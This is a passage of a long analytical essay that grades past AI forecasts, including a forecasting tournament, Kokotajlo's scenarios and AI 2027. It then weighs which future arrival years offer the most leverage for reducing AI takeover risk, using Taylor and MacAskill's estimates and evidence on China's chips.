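The best test for AI began in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on shorter-range questions. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to do:

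| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad has a Brier score of 0.95, almost the worst possible, and the experts' 8.6% has a score of 0.84. Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, and the four results aren't independent, because the rapid improvement of language models probably caused them all. Still, both groups underestimated progress in all four cases, and within only three years.

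The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for two climate technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. The AI results are therefore not good evidence that the experts were better forecasters, or that people should generally expect technology to move faster.

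The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly or events that were unlikely to happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant, but not clearly more accurate than the rule that trends would continue.

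People who did well on the tournament's short-run questions were neither more nor less worried about human extinction than those who did badly. The organisers had hoped that accuracy on these early questions would show whose views on the distant future to believe, but it did not. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

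### "What 2026 looks like"

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the next five years. He said he fully expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that a reader who didn't notice the date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the years since.

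*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) pulls 35 predictions out of the essay's first three years and grades each one:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

Kokotajlo's best predictions were about technology and money. He foresaw that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations (one of that year's big models, Grok-2, used about 3 × 10²⁵), and that AI companies would earn back the cost of training a model within a year or so. He did worse on society, expecting that chatbots would have captured most of their likely users by 2024 and that the excitement would fade. He also expected the chip industry to end its shortage by building many new factories, but only seven opened between 2022 and 2024, and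 none could make the most advanced chips. When a reader asked what he would change, he said he had overemphasized video games, and he wondered whether the internet had really split into separate political camps as he had predicted.

The grader spent about an hour on the whole list and relied mostly on intuition, so the percentages are rough. The grader also thought Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated what AI would be able to do. The record is impressive for someone writing before ChatGPT, but we hear about this essay because it turned out well, and nobody has graded all the forgotten blog posts from 2021. Kokotajlo anticipated this kind of criticism and challenged critics to produce an equally detailed story of their own, written in the same year, that did better.

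Over the three years graded, the share of Kokotajlo's detailed predictions that were correct fell from 78% at one year ahead to 44% at three. Some of that drop may reflect bolder predictions for the later years. Each year also had only 9 to 16 predictions, so changing one verdict would move that year's share by 6 to 11 percentage points. An earlier review used the same 0-to-2 scale to grade Isaac Asimov's predictions, which looked 36 years ahead on average. Asimov averaged 0.82, while Kokotajlo averaged well above 1.

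### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's next scenario was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). He and his coauthors chose 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened so far and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, counting from April 2025, AI would reach the scenario's end-of-2027 point in about the middle of 2029.

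The average hides very different results for different measures:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

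Even after the results were known, the grade depended on how the AI Futures Project scored the predictions. It weighted each category of prediction equally. If it had weighted each prediction equally instead, the median pace would have been 84%, partly because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was either slightly ahead of the forecast or a third behind it, depending on whether the project compared reality with a graph published with *AI 2027*, which contained an error, or with what its model had actually implied.

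In August Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The story's political predictions had held up less well. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government recognizes AI's importance in mid-2026, merges the country's AI projects and works hard to get computing power. As far as the team could tell, that hadn't happened. They also doubted that the leading American companies were as well protected against hackers and insiders as they are in the story. Their biggest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI, though they suspected that they had picked a poor survey to measure it. They were more accurate about China's technology, predicting that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones when the gap was about four months, judging by an index of many tests.

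In all of these cases, authors graded their own work. They published their misses, but an outsider might have chosen other measures. Ramez Naam would give a lower grade, because his figures from inside OpenAI show AI handling much shorter tasks than the scenario projected.

Judgments of the AI 2027 scenario have also shifted back and forth. In late 2025, after Kokotajlo had pushed his dates back, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus declared the scenario dead in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, writing that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term and never had been. A year later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's report on Anthropic to calculate that AI was speeding up AI research by more than it did in the scenario at that date, and they put reality five months ahead. In February, that speedup had been one of the measures lagging behind the scenario.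 METR's estimate is loose, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate of progress. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so Marcus may still be right. But anyone who changed a ten-year plan after each of these judgments would have changed it twice in about a year.

Other AI forecasts have had similarly mixed results. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts three of its eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade. The wrong one, that freely available models would fade away, depended on business strategy and China as well as on technology. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with predictions, has graded 69 of them since 2018, with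 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. These predictions looked only one year ahead, though the hit rate doesn't mean much without knowing how bold they were. Respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 overestimated the result on SWE-bench Verified (they forecast 88%, and it was 81%) and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue, which was about twice their forecast.

### Small errors in a growth rate

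Several of these misses were about speed, not direction. People knew that AI was getting better at mathematics and that companies were earning more, but they got the rate wrong. An error in a growth rate compounds. Suppose two forecasters agree about what AI can do today, but one thinks some ability doubles every seven months and the other every four:

| Years ahead | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Ratio between the two |
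|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 times | 8 times | 2.4 |
| 2 | 11 times | 64 times | 6 |
| 5 | 380 times | about 33,000 times | 86 |
| 8 | about 13,400 times | about 16.8 million times | about 1,250 |

After one year, the two forecasts are close enough that a noisy measurement might not distinguish them, but after eight years they are far apart. If the forecasts are for the length of task an AI can complete, starting at three hours, the slower one reaches tasks that would take one person about 20 years of full-time work. The faster one reaches tasks that would take 25,000 years, and it's not clear what that would mean.

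Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level are less sensitive to the assumed growth rate than forecasts of the level it will reach by a given date. An ability 64 times today's arrives after two years on the fast curve and three and a half on the slow one. An ability 16.8 million times today's arrives after eight years or fourteen. The gap between the dates grows from a year and a half to six years, in proportion to the time forecast, while the gap between the levels grows exponentially. This is some reason to be less suspicious of a forecast that AI will pass some threshold in the 2030s than of a detailed description of what AI will be able to do in 2034. Mowshowitz notes, however, that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can dramatically change when things happen. The table also assumes that each growth rate stays the same for eight years, which is true of few trends in technology.

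Forecasters do disagree this much about doubling times, even with the same data. In August Lifland and colleagues tried to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. They used coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI, and assumed that the gain (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Anthropic's staff surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The newest model was ahead of the company's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because researchers he respected felt that the growth was slower.

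He put uplift at 2 in August and thought programmers would become dispensable at about 20. The gain, which is uplift minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. That happens in spring 2027 if the gain doubles every two months, in November 2027 if it doubles every 3.5 months, and in May 2028 if it doubles every five months. Three readings of one survey thus give dates spread over a year, for an event at most two years away. If the event needed five times as many doublings, the dates would be spread over five years.

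### What people can see coming

Some facts about the 2030s are much easier to know. The United States will almost certainly hold presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and everyone who will be old enough to vote in 2036 is already about eight or older. The 1980 population forecast was good because most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born, and birth and death rates change slowly. Tetlock's nuclear specialists had a similar advantage, because a bomb takes years to build and a country that wants one usually leaves signs, such as reactors or a recently abandoned weapons programme.

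Political forecasts can be good, and technical ones can be poor. Kokotajlo did better on training runs than on chatbot users, partly because companies order chips and build data centres well before they use them. How voters or ministers will react to AI depends on events that haven't happened yet. A forecast of the size of a country's workforce in 2034 may be quite good, but a forecast of whether those people will have jobs can hardly be better than a guess.

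Powerful AI could also speed up things that usually change slowly, as in the submarine example, where it accelerates research on undersea sensing. Planners can use slow variables as a starting point for the 2030s, but they have to consider whether AI could change the speed of each one. For example, AI might well shorten the time a country needs to design a weapon, though it can't add eighteen-year-olds to the 2034 electorate.

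### The 2026 expert panel

Well-informed people still disagree about dates by decades. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public when AGI would exist. It defined AGI as an AI on sale to customers that meets two conditions:

- It can beat a 90th-percentile human professional, judged by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
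- It costs no more than five times as much to run as a person doing the same work.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of when more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date was 2047.

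The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. Multiplying the figures together gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% by the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because the figures are medians from different questions.

Part of the gap between the panel's 2050 date for AGI and the AI Futures Project's view that AI will probably replace a company's whole research staff in 2027 comes from the different milestones. The panel's definition of AGI requires excellence in every office occupation, so one occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date for years. An AI could take over AI research, or even cause a catastrophe, without meeting that definition, so 2050 is not the date when these experts expect dangerous or transformative AI.

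The rest of the gap is a real disagreement, and the panel's answers to another question suggest that the experts may be underestimating the pace of progress. The survey asked about METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% success. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the rise that the panel had expected over eight months had therefore happened in less than three weeks.

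The experts' short forecast also implied faster progress than their long one. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would manage eight-hour tasks by September 2027, but the median expert said 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, much closer to what their own short forecast implied, and the public said 2037. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, or they may have thought of 2030 as "a few years from now" without extrapolating the trend. People in Tetlock's study made a similar mistake when they raised their probabilities too little for longer periods.

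In the nine months before the survey, panel members raised their estimates of how much impact AI will have by 2040. The superforecasters' estimate rose by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and the experts' by 0.2. They all answered before METR reported on the speed-up at Anthropic. But a surprise on one benchmark doesn't show that the panel is wrong about office jobs across the economy, especially if, as Naam argues, AI does much worse on messy tasks inside companies than on tests.

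### Always five to ten years away

Forecasters have recently expected AI to progress more slowly than it has, but with other technologies the familiar mistake is to expect progress too soon. For generations, people have predicted that nuclear fusion was a few decades off, and inventors often promise that their device is five to ten years away. That timeline helps with raising money because it's soon enough to interest investors but far enough away that few people will remember to check.

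The tournament's experts showed the same optimism on its climate questions. Their forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was 60 times too high after only two years. *AI 2027* predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points in a few months, but they rose 2.5 points.

Planners who focus on 2031 to 2036 should be a little suspicious of their own dates. If they expect the decisive events in about seven years both in 2026 and again in 2029, the date reflects habit more than evidence. They can check for this by writing down now what should have happened by 2028 if the events are on course for 2033. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard does something similar, listing in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

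### Ranges and conditions

Forecasters who know this record usually widen the range that a model of AI progress produces. In August, for example, Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70% chance that AI would make programmers dispensable by January 2030, and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

Widening a range of dates is different from moving it later. Eli Lifland also distrusted the group's models and had long pushed his own dates back to allow for things they left out. That looked wise for a while, but in November he brought his dates forward along with his colleagues. Planners with a wide range can still rule out some confident forecasts. Nothing in the record supports being 95% sure of an arrival before 2029, or of one after 2036.

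Forecasters can also predict what would follow from an event, rather than when the event will happen. All the dates the AI Futures Project has given since August are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. People who disagree about dates can still agree on a conditional forecast. Kokotajlo and the median panel expert might both accept that if AI takes over most AI research, safety teams will have much less time to check each new model. A government can write rules for that case without deciding which year to expect it.

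Conditional plans work best when someone can soon measure whether their conditions are met. If Mythos's time horizon was three hours in May 2026, a seven-month doubling gives about 10 hours in May 2027, and a four-month doubling gives about 25. People can write a plan for each rate now, and METR's results should show by next summer which rate is closer.

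## Which years offer the most influence

The value of aiming at a year is the probability that AI arrives then, multiplied by the leverage people would have if it did, so even a very good forecast isn't enough to choose which years to plan for. The invented forecaster thinks 2029 is the most likely year, at 20%, and gives 2034 a 15% chance. But if a project would do 1.5 times as much good with AI arriving in 2034 as in 2029, aiming at 2034 is worth 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225, compared with 0.20 for 2029.

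People who favour the near years say that leverage is higher there because an early arrival of advanced AI is more neglected and more dangerous. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill say they think leverage also depends on how good the future would be if people did prevent an AI takeover. For example, preventing a takeover in 2027 does less good if a handful of people then seize power in 2028.

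### The worlds of 2027, 2035 and 2045

Taylor and MacAskill compare three worlds, in which AI first does all AI research and development without human help by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first. Most of the gains that follow come from better software, which can improve very fast, so one company or government might gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. Few industries outside software have adopted much AI, and governments have no binding international agreement on it. People who work on AI safety have plenty of money from investments in AI companies, but too little time to spend most of it well.

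The 2035 world closely resembles Ord's picture of that year. The United States probably still leads, but China or a newcomer could have overtaken today's leading companies. Society has had about a decade to get used to AI at the level of early 2026 or better. That might bring faster science and better tools for reasoning, but also more propaganda and a higher risk of engineered pandemics.

By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and AI has long been used throughout the economy. Safety researchers have had twenty more years to learn and save money, though they may have few good ways to spend it if the field is crowded or the important work has moved to China.

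Taylor and MacAskill also expect that if automation comes late, AI will improve more slowly afterwards. AI could speed up its own development by writing better software, designing better chips or building more chip factories. Software is the quickest of these to improve and probably the first that AI will automate. If better software is enough, automation comes early and progress is fast. Otherwise, progress has to wait for chips and factories, so automation comes later and AI improves more slowly. Slower progress gives governments more warning and safety researchers more time to use AI workers that are about as capable as people and still under human control.

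### Two ways to improve the future

Taylor and MacAskill distinguish between preventing an AI takeover and improving the future that follows if there is no takeover. Each has its own formula:

- Value of reducing takeover risk = risk removed × value of the future without a takeover
- Value of improving the future = size of the improvement × chance of avoiding a takeover

The newsletter version of the note, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, uses a scale on which a future after an AI takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1.

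Suppose people have an 80% chance of avoiding a takeover, and that the future would be worth 0.27 if they do. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.27, or 0.0027. Raising the value of the future from 0.27 to 0.28 is worth 0.01 × 0.80, or 0.008. On these figures, the second change is worth about three times as much as the first, but it might be much harder to achieve.

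To estimate what the future would be worth, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one. They then ask how likely it is that humanity, having avoided an AI takeover, will also avoid four other failures:

- Extreme concentration of power, with fewer than 20 people controlling almost all the world's resources.
- Another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers.
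- A shortage of people whose values would lead them, after careful thought, to something close to the best future.
- Failures of reflection or bargaining, for example if people fix their values too early or groups with different values can't make fair deals.

Each probability assumes that humanity has avoided the earlier failures, so multiplying all four gives the value of the future.

| Chance of avoiding | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
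|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Too few people with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Failed reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
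| Value of the future, recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor and MacAskill both value the 2035 world most. Taylor estimates that removing one percentage point of takeover risk in that world does as much good as removing about 1.3 points in the 2027 world. MacAskill puts the figure at about 1.5 points.

Taylor's printed result of 0.14 for 2045 looks wrong, because the four figures for that year multiply to 0.157. In the note, the future is worth 1.58 to 1.93 times as much in the 2035 world as in the 2045 world, but the recalculated range is 1.62 to 1.75. The order of the three worlds stays the same.

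MacAskill's estimates of value are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he is far less optimistic about people's values. He thinks it possible that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism, the view that we should do as much good as possible for everyone, would steer towards a near-best future. His lower estimates hardly affect the choice between dates, which depends on the ratios, but they do affect the choice between kinds of work. If humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a takeover, raising the value of the 2035 world by a hundredth of a point is worth as much as cutting takeover risk by about 3 percentage points on Taylor's figures and about 12 on MacAskill's.

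### How firm the ranking is

The 2035 world's advantage over the 2027 world comes almost entirely from the last two probabilities, about values and reflection. Without them, the 2035 future would be worth only 4% more than the 2027 one on Taylor's figures and 6% more on MacAskill's. These two probabilities are also the hardest to estimate. Taylor calls both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about reflection.

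The answer also depends on the reader's ethics. Someone who would be content with any future free of dictatorship and catastrophe, even one far from the best, has no reason to multiply by the last two probabilities. For that person, the 2027 and 2035 worlds are worth nearly the same, and the choice between them depends on how likely each is and how much risk people can remove in it.

Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge that their estimates deserve little weight. They had expected later worlds to be better because early ones seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds when they saw how much China might matter. A slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have led them to rate the 2027 world highest. They consider the idea of counting the value of the future more important than their estimates of it. Their two sets of estimates also support each other less than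 two independent studies would, since the two worked together and MacAskill credits Taylor with one of his arguments.

### Advice for researchers, funders and others

Researchers and policy specialists who know the field and can start immediately should probably focus on scenarios where AI arrives early if their goal is to prevent an AI takeover. This makes sense if they can remove at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much risk in a world where AI arrives in 2027 as in one where it arrives in 2035, which Taylor and MacAskill find plausible. If AI arrives soon, skilled people will be in short supply, rather than money.

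Funders trying to prevent a takeover should aim for years closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. If progress after automation is slow, funders may also have time to hire AIs to do research. Once an AI can do a job, a funder can pay for as many equally skilled copies as the budget allows.

The amount of money and number of people available can also grow in the meantime. The effective altruism community, a movement that includes many AI safety researchers and donors, has grown 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2.1 to 6. But growth can reverse. Of the $46 billion that donors had committed to effective altruism by 2021, $16.5 billion came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in 2022.

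Taylor and MacAskill tentatively advise people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, such as preventing coups, to aim at 2045. This work only matters if humanity avoids a takeover, which is more likely if safety research has had longer to develop and progress is slower. One argument against aiming at 2045 is that today's AI may be unusually safe, because models that learn from human writing pick up a deep understanding of human values, which later designs might lack. Another is that people who care about neglected questions, such as the welfare of digital minds, have more influence over today's AI companies than they would over a government project or a Chinese laboratory.

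The note came out in January 2026, when the 2027 world was almost two years away. It is now about one year away, so a researcher who starts today has roughly half as long to reduce risk before the end of 2027 and may find it harder to meet the threshold of 1.3 to 1.5. Taylor and MacAskill's broader advice was to aim takeover work at arrivals two to ten years ahead, which from January 2026 meant 2028 to 2036. That range includes nearly all the years in dispute.

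### China's chances

Taylor puts China's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage at 10% in the 2027 world, 30% in the 2035 one and 50% in the 2045 one. MacAskill's figures imply about 5%, 15% and 30%. Both think that if China gained this advantage, there would be about a 50% chance of fewer than 20 people ending up in control of almost everything. For the United States, their estimates of that chance range from 7% to 22%.

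China is well behind in AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for the American company Nvidia. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so together they will provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's chips. Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will almost certainly not close the gap by 2030.

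Chinese AI models have been only about six months behind American ones, partly because Chinese companies have other ways to get computing power. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, remote access to data centres accounts for almost a quarter of China's supply, and smuggled chips another fifth. An American rule has restricted remote access since November 2026. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot may have to delay its next flagship model until about the middle of 2027.

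China has other strengths, but they may not help much with the most advanced AI. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's plentiful electricity can't make up for its shortage of advanced chips. China also hasn't won back many of its researchers. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

This evidence supports a low figure for China in the 2027 world. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* likewise expects Chinese chipmaking to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. The evidence is a much weaker guide to 2035. Epoch AI expects China to develop its own advanced machines for printing circuits only after 2030, and Huawei plans its first AI chip with stacked layers of circuitry for 2030. If these projects succeed, their effects would come mainly from 2031 to 2036. An early sign may come in 2027,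 which the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

Readers can use Taylor's inputs to check how much these uncertainties matter. For 2035, she estimates a 30% chance of a Chinese advantage and a 55% chance of an American one. She puts the chance of extreme concentration at 50% in the Chinese case and 10% in the American case. The total risk is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.10, or about 20%. If China's chance were only 10% and the United States' chance were 75%, the risk would fall to 12.5%. The value of the 2035 future would rise from 0.27 to 0.30, making it look even better compared with the 2027 one.

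China matters more in the comparison between 2035 and 2045. If China were no more likely to gain the advantage in 2045 than in 2035, and people's values and reflection turned out as well as in the 2035 world, the 2045 future would be worth about 0.28 and the 2035 world would no longer be ahead. Taylor has other reasons to worry about 2045, though, including the risk that ideas spread widely and change people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse.

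People also disagree about how bad Chinese leadership would be. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* argues from a fairly utilitarian viewpoint that some common objections to the Chinese Communist Party matter less in the long run than they seem to. It suggests that a regime nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police what people say. But the regime might also keep doing so out of habit or conviction, and citizens couldn't stop it. The essay acknowledges that China's prospects look considerably worse to anyone who values democracy and human rights for their own sake. MacAskill suggests that state control of information might count in China's favour by protecting people from dangerously persuasive ideas, though overall he thinks an open society is more likely to let the best ideas win.

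### Slower progress after a late arrival

The 2035 world also looks better because Taylor and MacAskill expect AI to improve more slowly after it takes over AI research than it would in the 2027 world. Partly for this reason, Taylor puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at about 22% in the 2027 world and 10% in the 2035 world.

Progress might be just as fast in 2035. By then companies will probably own far more computing power than they do now. If AI research has stalled for lack of one important idea, whoever finds it could apply it to all those chips at once. A coup risk of 22% would reduce Taylor's value for the 2035 world to 0.25, still above the 0.21 for 2027. But fast progress might also leave people as little time to choose their values carefully as in 2027. If the chances for values and reflection fell to their 2027 levels as well, the value for the 2035 world would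 be 0.20, slightly below the 2027 figure.

Waiting is also dangerous, because AI might help someone make a biological weapon years before it helps anyone build reliable defences, and rival powers might go to war to stop each other from reaching superintelligence. Taylor's estimate of the chance of avoiding such catastrophes is only one percentage point lower for 2035 than for 2027. If each of those eight years carried an extra 1% risk of disaster, the value of the 2035 world would fall from 0.27 to 0.25. An extra 3.3% a year would eliminate its advantage over the 2027 world.

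### A lesson from a board game

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the game of kalah to address the question in his undated blog post *Against long term thinking*. In high school, he wrote a program to play kalah, in which players move stones around a board and try to capture them. A typical game lasts 20 to 30 moves. In the version he describes, the first player to run out of stones wins all the stones left on the opponent's side, so a player can gain many stones at the end.

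At first the program looked four or five moves ahead. It won a few stones along the way, but a person could beat it by planning for the later windfall. After Irving improved it to look seven or eight moves ahead, it won every game by a wide margin, even though it still couldn't search to the end for most of the game.

The program chose moves that would win it the most stones within eight moves. The player with more safe options on move five tends to win the stones on moves six to eight, so by maximising those stones the program was in effect maximising its control of the board. It played only the first move of each plan, then looked eight moves ahead again. By the time the end of the game was within eight moves, the program already had control and could win a large number of stones.

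Irving concluded that people should look far enough ahead to include the point where control is decided, but needn't look much further. He thought that point would be the arrival of AI as capable as people, which would almost entirely determine who has control. He was criticising the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think about the next 10,000 years, and recommended looking 10 to 50 or perhaps 100 years ahead instead. Climate change also matters over long periods, but people will have to deal with it within the next hundred years anyway.

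His rule gives a much shorter horizon if AI comes soon. By June 2026, when Tom Reed interviewed him, Irving expected that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. If it does, and it settles who has control, a horizon of two or three years would be long enough. If control is settled in 2034 instead, people who plan only for 2028 are not looking far enough ahead, like the program that saw only four or five moves ahead.

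The kalah program had the rules and could measure its position by counting stones. Nobody has an equally good measure of who is ahead in AI, or knows when AI will decide who has control. The invented forecaster would have to look as far as 2050 to be 90% sure of including the arrival of transformative AI, and so has to choose how much of the risk to cover. The program could also make a new plan after each move without losing any work, whereas people who abandon a half-finished project lose much of theirs. If Wang is right that the first country to build superintelligence may not dominate the others, the struggle for control could continue long after superintelligence arrives.

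### Combining probability and leverage

The formulas can be combined with the invented forecaster's probabilities for arrival, which are 30% by the end of 2029, 30% in 2031 or 2034, and 40% in 2040 or later. Taylor's three worlds can represent these periods, with the recalculated 0.157 used for the last one.

Now suppose that a researcher who can start immediately would remove 3 units of takeover risk by aiming at the early period, 2 by aiming at the middle one and 1 by aiming at the late one. A unit might be a thousandth of a percentage point. A funder would remove 1, 2 and 1.5 units. Multiplying the probability, the risk removed and the value of the future gives:

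| Who | Aim at arrival by 2029 | Aim at 2031 to 2034 | Aim at 2040 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.30 × 3 × 0.21 = 0.19 | 0.30 × 2 × 0.27 = 0.16 | 0.40 × 1 × 0.157 = 0.06 |
| Funder | 0.30 × 1 × 0.21 = 0.06 | 0.30 × 2 × 0.27 = 0.16 | 0.40 × 1.5 × 0.157 = 0.09 |

The late period is the most likely, and the researcher and the funder agree on the probability of each period. But the researcher does best by aiming at the early period, and the funder by aiming at the middle one.

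The funder's choice of the middle period is fairly secure, since it is worth almost twice as much as the next best option. The researcher's choice of the early period is less secure, because the middle period becomes the better target if the researcher can remove only 2.5 units in the early one, perhaps because of a slow start. The middle period also becomes better if it is 33% likely and the early one 27%, or if the researcher uses MacAskill's values of the future instead of Taylor's.

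Someone who wants to improve the future in other ways would multiply by the chance of avoiding a takeover. If that chance is 60% in the early period, 75% in the middle one and 85% in the late one, the same improvement is worth 0.18, 0.225 and 0.34 respectively. This person would prefer the early period to the late one only if they could improve the future almost twice as much in it.

In practice people choose projects, and a project can help in more than one period. Its full value is the sum over all of them. Compare a quick technical project with a slow one, such as building a new research field:

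| Period | Probability | Value of the future | Risk removed by the quick project | Risk removed by the slow project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2029 | 30% | 0.21 | 3 | 0 |
| 2031 to 2034 | 30% | 0.27 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2040 or later | 40% | 0.157 | 0.5 | 2 |

The quick project is worth 0.19 + 0.12 + 0.03, or 0.34, and the slow one is worth 0.24 + 0.13, or 0.37. The slow project is worth more, even though it is useless in the period when the researcher has the most leverage, because it does more good in each of the other two.

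Which project is worth more depends on the probability of an early arrival. If the ratio between the two later periods stays the same, the quick project is worth more when an early arrival is more than about 33% likely. Ord's figure of about 20% for the next five years would make the slow project worth 40% more than the quick one. Kokotajlo would give at least a 50% chance for 2028 or earlier, and a 50% chance would make the quick project worth about 60% more than the slow one. Averaging Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views gives 35% or a little higher, which slightly favours the quick project. The three were forecasting different milestones, so the comparison is rough.

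## Whether action now can steer the outcome

Comparing the leverage of different years assumes that someone who starts today can still steer what happens in 2034. That is true only if three conditions hold. The outcome must still depend on what people do. The effect of their action must last until it matters. And they must know which direction is better, or they could do lasting harm.

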